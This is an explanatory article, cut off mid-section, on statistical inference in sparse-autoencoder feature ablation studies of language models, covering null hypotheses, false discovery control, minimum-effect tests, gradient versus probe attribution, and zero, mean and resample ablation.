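# Statistical Inference and False Discovery Control in Large-Scale Feature Ablation Studies

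## What a large feature ablation study does

A feature ablation study is an experiment on a trained neural network, now usually a language model. Researchers remove one internal feature while the network processes a text, let the rest of the computation run, and record how the output changes. A large study repeats this for hundreds or thousands of features and produces a list of those that matter for some behaviour, such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Running the experiment mostly takes computing time. It is harder to determine how many features are on the list by chance and what can be concluded about the rest.

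### Activations, the residual stream and logits

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in this field, has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The Alignment Forum post *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* describes it as a communication channel between the components of the network, a description that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

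After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The other common output measure is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Loss rises when the model predicts worse.

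### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features

The individual numbers in an activation vector (the neurons) are rarely interpretable, because one neuron tends to respond in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that the network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in the activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to recover those directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation $x$ as

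$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature's direction, a vector of length one, and the full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. The number $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is the feature's strength on input $x$, and a feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. The offset $b$ is the same for all inputs. The error $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce.

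The SAE computes the feature strengths by multiplying the activation by a learned matrix, adding a learned offset and setting small results to zero. For the last step, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate learned threshold for each feature, while other designs keep only the $k$ largest values. Training then balances a small reconstruction error against a small number of firing features. Neither goal involves the language model's output, though McDougall and colleagues do fine-tune some of their SAEs on the model's predictions afterwards. A feature can therefore be in the dictionary because it helps describe the activations, yet have no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour. This is a large part of why researchers run ablations.

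McDougall and colleagues released SAE dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models with about 16,000 to about a million features. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 fire on any given token. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses a smaller dictionary of 16,384 features at every layer of Gemma-3-27B, with 10 to 20 firing at a time. The example here is a dictionary of that size.

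### One ablation, step by step

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran about the simplest version of the experiment. They picked features tied to a single word, so that it was obvious which output to watch. For one feature, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on a text as normal. Save the activation $a$ at the SAE's layer, and the logit of the feature's word.
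2. Pass $a$ through the SAE to get the feature's strength $f_i$ at that position.
3. Replace $a$ with $a - f_i v_i$, which subtracts the strength times the direction.
4. Run the later layers on the edited activation and read the logit again.
5. Take the new logit minus the old one. A negative number means that the word became less likely relative to the alternatives.
6. Average over every position where the feature fires.

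Cho and colleagues drew the positions from 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens, and dropped any feature that fired at fewer than five of them.

Some studies describe the edit differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) encodes the activation, sets the chosen strengths to zero, decodes the result and adds the original error $\epsilon(x)$ back before returning it to the model. For a single feature, the two methods are equivalent, since both remove only $f_i v_i$ from the equation above. If the error were not added back, the edited run would also lose everything that the SAE fails to capture, and Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupts a model. Both methods set the strength to zero, while other kinds of ablation substitute an average or a value from another input.

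The effect of ablating a feature can't be read off the feature's strength or its correlation with the answer. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. When Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated one feature in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the probability rose to 0.403, so the feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer on this prompt. That feature ranked 23rd by how features' activations vary with the model's output. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, even though it changed the activation by four times as much. Guo, Li and Chen chose this prompt after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

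The result also depends on what the researchers measure. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablates features that respond to particular names, in sentences where the model must pick one of two people, and measures the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Removing a feature reduces this difference by 0.67 on average when the feature's preferred name is the right answer, and has almost no effect on other prompts. Averaged over all prompts, the same feature would look much weaker. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. It is never negative, so it can't show whether removing a feature made the prediction better or worse. Noël also notes that a typical feature in one released dictionary fires at about 103 positions in the test texts, and that most studies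 measure at the position where it fires most strongly without reporting this.

### From one ablation to a table

Repeating the procedure fills a table with one row per feature and one column per prompt. Each cell holds the change in output, and the average of a row is that feature's ablation effect. With 16,384 features and 1,000 prompts, the table has about 16 million cells, each of which could in principle need its own partial run of the model.

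In practice, most cells in the feature-by-prompt table don't need an ablation run. A feature that doesn't fire on a prompt contributes nothing, so subtracting it has exactly zero effect. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), a small study of this kind, selected 71 features on one set of 18 contexts and tested them on 18 new ones. Only 57 fired on any of the new contexts, and these gave 303 ablations, compared with 1,026 cells in a full 57-by-18 table.

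At the other extreme, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a network trained on biological cell data. It ablates each of the 4,065 features in one layer that fire often enough, using 20 cells per feature, and records the effect on every feature in three later layers. It calls 1,393,850 effects significant because they meet a minimum size and a minimum consistency. With so few cells, some effects can pass these cutoffs by chance, and the total doesn't show how many did.

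Marks and colleagues use less computation by estimating the effects of all features at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the activation. The simplest version needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs. It works well for most of the network but underestimates effects in the earliest layers. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gradient predictions got the sign of a single-feature ablation right in 91–97% of the cases with a nonzero effect. A study can therefore screen a whole dictionary with gradients and run exact ablations only on the promising candidates. This doesn't solve the statistical problem, because the screening still searches through thousands of features.

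### What a test does for one row

Nearly every feature that fires has an average effect that isn't exactly zero, so having a nonzero effect is a nearly useless criterion. Repeating an ablation on the same prompt gives the same number, up to rounding, so the uncertainty in the average comes from the choice of prompts. Researchers test a sample of prompts to make a claim about all prompts of that kind, and a different sample would have given a different average.

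A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is the statement being tested for rejection. In an ablation study, the null hypothesis might be that removing one feature lowers the target logit no more than removing a comparable feature does. Suppose a researcher ablates each feature in turn on 100 independent prompts, and the feature of interest lowers the logit more on 62 of them. If the two features were interchangeable, this would be like getting at least 62 heads in 100 fair coin tosses, which has a probability of about 0.01. This is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value also does not show that an effect is important, because with enough prompts even a trivial shift in the logit will produce one.

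The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a chosen cutoff, by convention 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test at this cutoff produces a false positive at most 5% of the time. Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. If the feature does more damage on 62% of prompts, the coin-toss test at 0.05 will detect the effect about three times in four with 100 prompts, but only about one time in six with 20. Low power is a serious problem for SAE features because many of them fire rarely. A rare feature may have only a handful of informative cells in its row, so failing the test is very weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

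### What changes with 16,384 rows

Suppose that none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary matters for the behaviour under study, and a researcher tests each one at 0.05. The expected number of false positives is

$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$$

So the study would report about 819 relevant features, each with a seemingly convincing p-value, when none are relevant. The expected count is the same even if the tests are correlated. Across all layers of Gemma-2-2B at this width, which have 425,984 features in total, the expected count is about 21,300.

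Most findings can still be false when some features in the dictionary are relevant. Suppose 200 of the 16,384 features matter and the test has 80% power. It detects 160 of them, along with about 809 irrelevant ones, so five out of six features on the list are wrong. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* stresses that the 5% error rate is not the share of false results among the findings. That share also depends on power and on the number of real effects, which nobody knows beforehand.

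Two error rates describe the list as a whole. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries, where the share counts as zero if there are no discoveries. Without correction, the FWER rises quickly with the number of tests. For $k$ independent tests of true null hypotheses at cutoff $\alpha$, it is $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, this exceeds one half with 14 tests and 99% with 100.

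Running many tests produces some false positives by chance, a problem other sciences met first. In brain imaging, standard analyses that didn't correct for multiple tests found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, argues that SAE studies have the same problem, even when they intervene on features. Ablation gives better evidence about each feature than correlation does, but a study that runs 16,384 ablation tests can still produce many false positives.

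Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) show in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* that correcting for the number of tests isn't enough either. They gave the small model GPT-2 300 sentences in which it had to name the right one of two people, and tested which of 24,576 features fired differently when it failed. After a strict correction that controls the FWER, 146 features passed. The strongest was a feature for cryptographic keys, which fired almost only on the 45 sentences where someone hands over "the keys", and the model failed 42 of those. Ablating the feature didn't fix these failures, and the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. When they regenerated the sentences with different random seeds, the feature ranked first in only one of five runs.

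The correction worked, since the feature's firing really was associated with failure in those 300 sentences. But that association doesn't show that the feature caused the failures. The first thing to settle about any list of "relevant" features is therefore what "relevant" means, which depends on the intervention, the inputs, and the output used to judge the effect.

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so an ablation study needs a baseline for comparison. Cho and colleagues compared their single-word features with randomly drawn features of similar strength from the same SAE, and found that removing the single-word features did significantly more damage to the target word in 178 of 208 layers. Each test covered a layer's whole group of features, so the result doesn't establish the effect of any particular feature.

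The other two questions are how uncertain the results are and how many errors the final list contains. Uncertainty matters because a new sample of prompts can change the ranking, as it did for the keys feature.

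## What it means to say a feature is causally relevant

"Causally relevant" can mean at least five things, and a feature can pass a test for one of them while failing the others. To define them, let $d_i(x)$ be the drop in the target output on input $x$ from ablating feature $i$, and let the ablation effect $\theta_i$ be the average of this drop over a stated set of inputs.

| Name | Claim about the feature | Null hypothesis |
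|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removing it changes the output | $\theta_i = 0$ |
| Minimum effect | Removing it lowers the output by a meaningful amount | $\theta_i \le \delta$ |
| Matched control | Removing it does more damage than removing a similar feature | $\theta_i \le \theta_{\text{control}}$ |
| Specificity | Removing it does more damage on its concept than elsewhere | $\theta_i^{\text{concept}} \le \theta_i^{\text{other}}$ |
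| Sufficiency | Switching it on produces the behaviour | $s_i \le \delta_s$ |

The researcher sets $\delta$, the smallest drop that matters, before seeing the results. In the last row, $s_i$ is the average rise in the output when the researcher switches the feature on in inputs where it was off, and $\delta_s$ is the rise that would count as producing the behaviour.

Suppose removing a "plural noun" feature lowers the logit of "are" by 0.3 on sentences with plural subjects. This is a meaningful drop if $\delta$ is 0.1. But if removing a similar feature lowers the logit by 0.4, the drop doesn't set this feature apart, which is why studies use matched controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, compares the damage from deleting one direction with that from deleting 500 random ones. And if removing the plural feature also lowers the logit by 0.3 on sentences without plurals, the effect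 isn't specific to plurals. To test specificity, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) subtracts the increase in loss elsewhere from the increase on the concept, divides by the standard error, and requires a result above 1.96. A very small effect can pass this test if it is confined to the concept.

Sufficiency is a separate property, because a feature can be enough to produce a behaviour that persists after the feature is removed, for example when a second feature also produces it. Even a feature that passes all five tests may not explain how the network normally works. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but explaining the unmodified computation takes further evidence.

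### Why an effect of exactly zero is so rare

Many tests use the zero null by default, although it is almost always false for a feature that fires. One can see why before running any experiment:

1. The feature fires on some of the inputs under study, so ablating it changes the activation there.
2. The later layers turn that activation into an output through a very smooth function. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer with smooth activation functions is real-analytic in its weights and input embeddings, which means that a convergent power series describes it around every point.
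3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a plane. So unless the network's design rules out any effect, an ablation has exactly zero effect only for an infinitely thin set of possible weights.
4. A finite vocabulary and a finite context length allow only finitely many inputs, so the average effect is a finite sum of such functions. Positive and negative effects could cancel exactly, but this would again take an exact coincidence.

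Nikolaou and colleagues used this reasoning to show that two different prompts almost never give the same final activation. Extending it to ablations isn't quite a proof, because the SAE's directions depend on the network's weights. Still, nothing in SAE training pushes a feature's effect on the output to exactly zero.

An edit can have an effect of exactly zero even when the feature fires on the inputs. This happens when the edited token comes after the one where the researcher reads the output. It also happens in GPT-2 when the edit adds the same number to every coordinate, because every later layer subtracts the mean of the activation before using it. Nikolaou and colleagues also name quantisation (rounding weights or activations to a coarse grid) and non-smooth activation functions as sources of exact ties.

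Outside these cases, whether a feature is "significant" under the zero null mostly depends on how many prompts the researcher uses. If the drop has standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts, a two-sided test at 0.05 has 80% power with about

$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\theta_i}\right)^2$$

independent prompts. An average drop of 0.01 logits, which changes a token's odds by about 1%, needs roughly 3,100 prompts if the standard deviation is 0.2. That's a small experiment by current standards. Controlling the false discovery rate wouldn't remove such features from the list either, since rejecting the zero null for them is correct. The list could have an FDR near zero and still consist mostly of features that nobody should care about.

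### Whether testing makes sense in a deterministic network

One might conclude that significance tests are inappropriate here, because the network is deterministic, researchers can compute every effect to many decimal places, and the null hypothesis is false anyway.

These are two objections, and only one of them holds up.

Even when the computation is deterministic, a feature's effect on prompts that nobody ran is uncertain, and most claims cover such prompts. If a study runs every input its claim covers, such as all country names in one fixed template, the researcher can compare the computed average with $\delta$ directly, without a test.

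The other objection, that the null hypothesis is false anyway, is correct about the zero null but doesn't apply to the other nulls in the table, because nobody can know in advance whether a feature's effect exceeds 0.1 logits or exceeds a matched control's. Other fields also test against a minimum effect instead of zero. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) notes that large datasets can give significant results from a signal that explains only 1% of the variance, and lets users set the null at the smallest effect that would justify acting. One of its examples is a school that needs a minimum benefit from smaller classes to justify the cost of hiring teachers.

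### A minimum-effect test with numbers

Consider two made-up features. Removing feature A lowers the target logit by 0.02 on average, and removing feature B lowers it by 0.15. Both drops have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, and the researcher has set $\delta = 0.1$, which is about a 10% change in odds. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar d_i - \delta}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d_i$ is the observed average drop. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the usual test against zero. If the observed averages equal the true ones, the one-sided p-values are:

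| Prompts | A, against zero | A, against 0.1 | B, against zero | B, against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | > 0.999 | < 10⁻⁵⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | > 0.999 | < 10⁻⁵⁰ | < 10⁻⁵⁰ |

With more prompts, feature A becomes overwhelmingly significant against zero and never comes close to passing the minimum-effect test. Feature B passes both.

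Failing the minimum-effect test doesn't show that A's effect is below 0.1. To show that, the researcher has to reverse the null hypothesis to $\theta_i \ge 0.1$. With 100 prompts, this test gives a p-value of 0.004, so even the small study can rule out a meaningful effect.

The choice of $\delta$ is a judgement call, which is an obvious weakness. Reporting a lower confidence bound helps because readers can apply their own threshold. For B with 100 prompts, the one-sided 95% bound is $0.15 - 1.645 \times 0.03 \approx 0.101$, so the test rejects the null hypothesis for any $\delta$ up to about 0.10.

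Another version makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *AICO* (2025) tests whether masking an input worsens a predictive model's predictions, with the null hypothesis that the median effect is at most some threshold. It applies the coin-toss test to the number of samples above the threshold, and the same arithmetic works for ablations. With 200 independent prompts, at least 113 must exceed the threshold to reject the null at the 0.05 level. If a feature's drop exceeds 0.05 on 118 prompts and 0.1 on only 94, the p-values are about 0.007 and 0.82, so the data support a median drop above 0.05 but not above 0.1.

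The median can hide the effect of a sparse feature, though. If a feature fires on fewer than half of the prompts, its median effect is zero, however large the effect is on the prompts where it fires. The researcher then has to restrict the claim to those prompts or test the mean.

### Finding a feature by association

All five claims are about what happens when someone changes the feature. But researchers usually find candidate features by looking for ones whose strength correlates with the behaviour.

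*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence on a linear truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to predict some label. The paper ranks SAE features twice, first by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

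They then ablated groups of features on prompts that tell the model to answer incorrectly. Removing features from both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Equally large groups that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random groups flipped 1%. The gap was smaller when they chose features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Part of the gap arises because alignment with the probe doesn't depend on whether a feature ever fires on these prompts. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, the features they selected flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the features best aligned with the probe.

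### What association leaves undetermined

Guo and colleagues turned this mismatch into a theory. They start by defining the quantity of interest, which they call the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the model's activation on a prompt, $F(H)$ is the resulting output (the log-probability of the answer, rescaled within each task), $\Delta(H)$ is the intervention's edit to the activation, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient of the output. When the edit zeroes a feature at one position, the expression inside the average is minus the feature's strength times the slope of the output along the feature's direction. The attribution is therefore the effect the intervention would have if the output changed linearly with the activation.

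Their first result is that observational data generally can't determine this number. Natural prompts show the output only at the activations they produce. Take two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a unit vector $v$ perpendicular to $x_2 - x_1$. Adding $t\,v^\top(x - x_1)$ to the output function doesn't change its value at either activation, so every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient stays the same. But the slope along $v$ changes by $t$, which can be any number. The data are therefore compatible with an intervention along $v$ having a large positive effect, a large negative one, or none.

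Anyone with access to the model's weights can still learn an intervention's effect by computing the gradient or running the ablation. The result also depends on how much of the activation space the prompts cover. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most 11 prompts with the same task, answer and length. The activations in each group span at most 10 directions, and over 99% of a typical edit lay outside them. With enough varied prompts, the activations might span the whole space, and this particular argument would no longer apply.

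Their second result explains why a probe's prediction can still be wrong. They fit a linear probe that predicts the output from the feature's score at the last token, and multiply its coefficient by the average change that the intervention makes to that score. The difference between this prediction and the attribution is exactly

$$\text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

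The Stein residual can arise when the output is a nonlinear function of the activation, because the slope of a regression line fitted across many prompts can then differ from the average of the slopes at the individual prompts. The residual is zero if the function is linear or if the activations follow a normal distribution.

The omitted-variable term arises when a feature varies with something else that the intervention doesn't change. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate fits perfectly and predicts that raising that coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the actual effect is zero. Edits at tokens that the probe doesn't use also contribute to this term.

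The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablation because the size of the edit varies between prompts. Suppose a feature fires with strength 10 on one prompt in ten, and the output has a slope of 0.5 along the feature's direction on that prompt and zero on the others. Multiplying the average strength (1) by the average slope (0.05) predicts an average drop of 0.05, but the actual average is 0.5. Features that fire rarely are especially prone to this error. In Guo and colleagues' data, the covariance part of the attribution was larger than the part based on averages for 17–52% of the feature–task pairs, depending on the model.

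### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on four models, with an SAE at one layer of each and eleven tasks such as recalling capitals, finding antonyms and simple addition. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. The main ablation test, which they specified in advance, zeroed one feature at a time and compared the real change in output with both predictions:

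| Model | Gradient, correct sign | Probe, correct sign | Gradient, correlation with real effect | Probe, correlation with real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign rates are worse than chance partly because of the scoring. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that doesn't fire there, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. Their later analysis is a fairer comparison because it uses probes that average over all positions and almost never predict exactly zero. These probes still disagreed with the attribution's sign in 16–54% of cases, so the scoring rule accounts for only some of the problem.

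On the two Gemma models, gradients nearly always predicted the direction of an effect correctly but were much less reliable in predicting its size. This matters for a minimum-effect test, which depends on how large the effect is.

Gradients predicted the effects of small steering edits, which add a little of a feature's direction to the activation, very well. For all 380 feature–task pairs, the gradient attribution was closer to the real effect than the probe coefficient, which was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The straight-line approximation fails for bigger edits. When the added amount reached five times the feature's maximum observed strength, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for most of the features that the discovery method had selected.

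Choosing features by attribution also gave larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than choosing them by correlation, in all 28 combinations of model and task. Some advantage was to be expected, because the procedure picks the set with the largest predicted effect, but it might not have carried over to new prompts. None of this shows that a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, which Guo and colleagues leave as a broader question.

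### When gradients can replace ablations

The gradient estimate is the first term of a Taylor expansion. If an intervention changes an activation by $\delta a$, then

$$F(a + \delta a) - F(a) = \nabla F^\top \delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta a^\top \mathcal{H}\,\delta a + \text{remainder}$$

where the matrix $\mathcal{H}$ holds the second derivatives and describes how the output curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the curvature of the later network. They propose a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. It takes one extra backward pass, and a score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's magnitude or even its sign.

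The accuracy of gradient estimates depends on what the researcher edits. For attention heads and neurons, Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In GPT-2, gradients underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4, which moved it from 7th place to 27th. For SAE features at two layers of the same model, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 and 0.9999, over about 2,500 effects per layer. This is probably because one feature is a much smaller part of the activation than a head's whole output.

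Guo and colleagues found lower correlations on the Gemma models, which suggests that the near-perfect GPT-2 result doesn't hold for every model. A study that screens a dictionary with gradients should therefore also check the reliability score and not rely on the gradient estimates in the final test.

### A correct direction that never fires

A feature can fail an ablation test even when its direction is exactly right. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and retains 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activations and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

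In the final, deterministic version of the audit, a good SAE recovered all 22 features, but for two of them (9%) the matching SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present. A deliberately degraded SAE recovered 18, of which three (17%) had this problem. The 77% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run and counts 17 out of 22 best matches, only one of which had passed the 0.90 threshold.

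The failures in the good SAE had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so they were not borderline matches. The toy network had stored pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE learned one direction for each pair. Since an SAE feature can't have negative strength, it fires for one member of the pair and never for the other. Ablating it therefore has exactly zero effect on the second member, which is one of the exceptions to the argument about smooth networks.

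Yet when Bal forced the same SAE feature to a negative value, the missing member's output rose 203 times as much as the other outputs in one case and 310 times as much in another. So the feature's direction passes a sufficiency test even though the feature fails every ablation test. Strictly, this is evidence about the direction and not the feature, since the SAE would never assign the feature that negative value.

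These rates come from one training run of a toy model, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in language models. Bal also checked 83 concepts in a GPT-2 SAE with a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the matching features never fired on its concept.

### A label that doesn't fit

A feature can also have a real effect but be mislabelled. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seem to represent reasoning because they fire more strongly on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. They took the 100 features with the largest standardised difference for each combination of model, layer and dataset. They counted a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fired on reasoning, kept firing when the reasoning was reworded, and stayed inactive on other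 text that merely contained typical phrases such as "therefore".

The first test inserted a few words strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text, which raised the activation of 45–90% of the features. This range is generous because it includes small effects and takes the strongest result from several ways of inserting words, which makes chance positives more likely. If only large effects are counted, the range falls to 23–66%.

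For 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words, a language model then wrote counterexamples, both ordinary text that made the feature fire and reworded reasoning that didn't. Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. This is strong evidence against the simple label "reasoning", but the test is strict enough that a feature mixing some reasoning with a verbal habit would also fail. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could also be spread over many features.

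These experiments change the input and measure the feature's response, so they test what the feature detects, not how it affects the output. A small steering experiment in the same paper gives limited evidence about the effect on output. Strongly boosting one of the top three features cut Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is a large drop, although the paper describes its steering results as minimal changes or degradations. The resulting accuracy is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention may have disrupted the model's answers in general. Comparing this drop with the drop on tasks that need no reasoning would test for this.

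## Zero, mean and resample ablation

Most of the null hypotheses so far involve removing a feature, but a network has no off switch for one. The researcher has to put some other number in place of the feature's strength, and that number determines what the experiment measures. All the common methods make the same edit to the activation:

$$a \to a + \big(r - f_i(x)\big)\,v_i$$

They differ only in the replacement value $r$:

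| Ablation | Replacement value $r$ | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The change if the feature were absent |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[f_i(X)]$ | The change if the feature kept its average strength but carried no information about this input |
| Resample | $f_i(x')$ | The change if the feature had the value it takes on another input |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_r \mathbb{E}\,L(M_r(X), M(X))$ | The least damage that any fixed value can do |

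The averages run over a reference set of inputs that the researcher chooses, and the donor $x'$ is a random input from that set. In the last row, $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M_r(X)$ is its output with the feature's strength held at $r$, and the loss $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value and the reference distribution implicit. "The effect of ablating" a feature can then refer to different quantities in different papers.

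### Two features and a linear readout

Suppose the output is the feature's strength plus terms that the ablation doesn't affect. The ablation then changes the output by exactly $r - f_i(x)$. Take one feature with a strength of 4 on every prompt, and another with a strength of 10 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5.

| Feature and prompts | Zero | Mean | Resample, averaged over donors |
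|---|---|---|---|
| Constant feature, all prompts | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare feature, where it fires | −10 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Rare feature, where it is silent | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rare feature, all prompts | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All of these answers are correct. The output would fall by 4 without the constant feature, but the feature does not help distinguish one prompt from another. For the rare feature, the −9.5 under resampling is an average over donors. 95% of them have a strength of 0 and give −10, and the other 5% have a strength of 10 and give no change.

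The last row can be misleading when the readout is linear. Mean ablation then has an average effect of exactly zero for every feature, because the increases and decreases cancel over the reference prompts. To detect an effect, the researcher has to average only over prompts where the feature fires, or use a measure like the loss, in which opposite changes don't cancel.

Mean and resample ablation also edit prompts where the feature is inactive, so skipping those prompts to save computation is only valid for zero ablation. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 213 of 756 feature–task pairs involved a feature that never fired at the last token but had a non-negligible estimated effect through earlier tokens. Zero ablation makes no edit at that last token, whereas mean ablation sets the feature to its average strength there. For an edit at one token, the formulas for zero and mean ablation imply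 that their effects differ, to first order, by the reference mean times the average slope of the output along the feature's direction. The two methods should therefore nearly agree for a feature whose mean is close to zero, but can differ a lot for one that is always on.

With a nonlinear output, the methods can give average effects with different signs. Suppose the output rises with the rare feature's strength but levels off at 2. Where the feature fires, zero ablation changes the output by −2, mean ablation by −1.5 and resampling by −1.9 on average. Averaged over all prompts, the changes are −0.1, +0.4 and 0. Mean ablation raises the average output because it adds 0.5 on the 95% of prompts where the feature does not fire, which outweighs the loss of 1.5 on the other 5%.

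### Removing a contribution or a whole direction

The edit above removes only what the SAE attributes to the feature. Some researchers instead project out the whole direction, replacing $a$ with $a - (v_i^\top a)\,v_i$. This removes more, because the directions in a dictionary overlap:

$$v_i^\top a = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\, v_i^\top v_j + v_i^\top b + v_i^\top \epsilon$$

If the feature has strength 2 and another feature of strength 5 has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it, the projection removes $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$ units, ignoring the offset and the error. On a prompt where the tested feature is inactive and the other one is active at the same strength, it still removes 1.5. A projection therefore tests whether the network uses anything along that direction, and a large effect isn't evidence about the SAE feature in particular. The projection also has a mean version, $\mu + P(a - \mu)$,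 where $\mu$ is the average activation and $P$ removes the direction. This keeps the average amount along the direction and removes the variation around it.

The measured effect of an ablation can also depend on whether the SAE's error term is kept. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, set one feature at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back. They compare the result with the unablated reconstruction, so the missing error isn't counted as damage from the feature. But they still measure effects in a model that runs on reconstructed activations, and because later layers are nonlinear, a feature can have a different effect there than in the original model. Keeping the error avoids this problem when the claim is about the original model.

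### Earlier evidence from activation patching

Researchers faced the same choice before they had SAEs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied a method that works in the opposite direction from ablation. They corrupted a prompt, restored one component's activation from the normal run, and measured how much this recovered the right answer. They corrupted prompts either by adding large random noise to the key words or by replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

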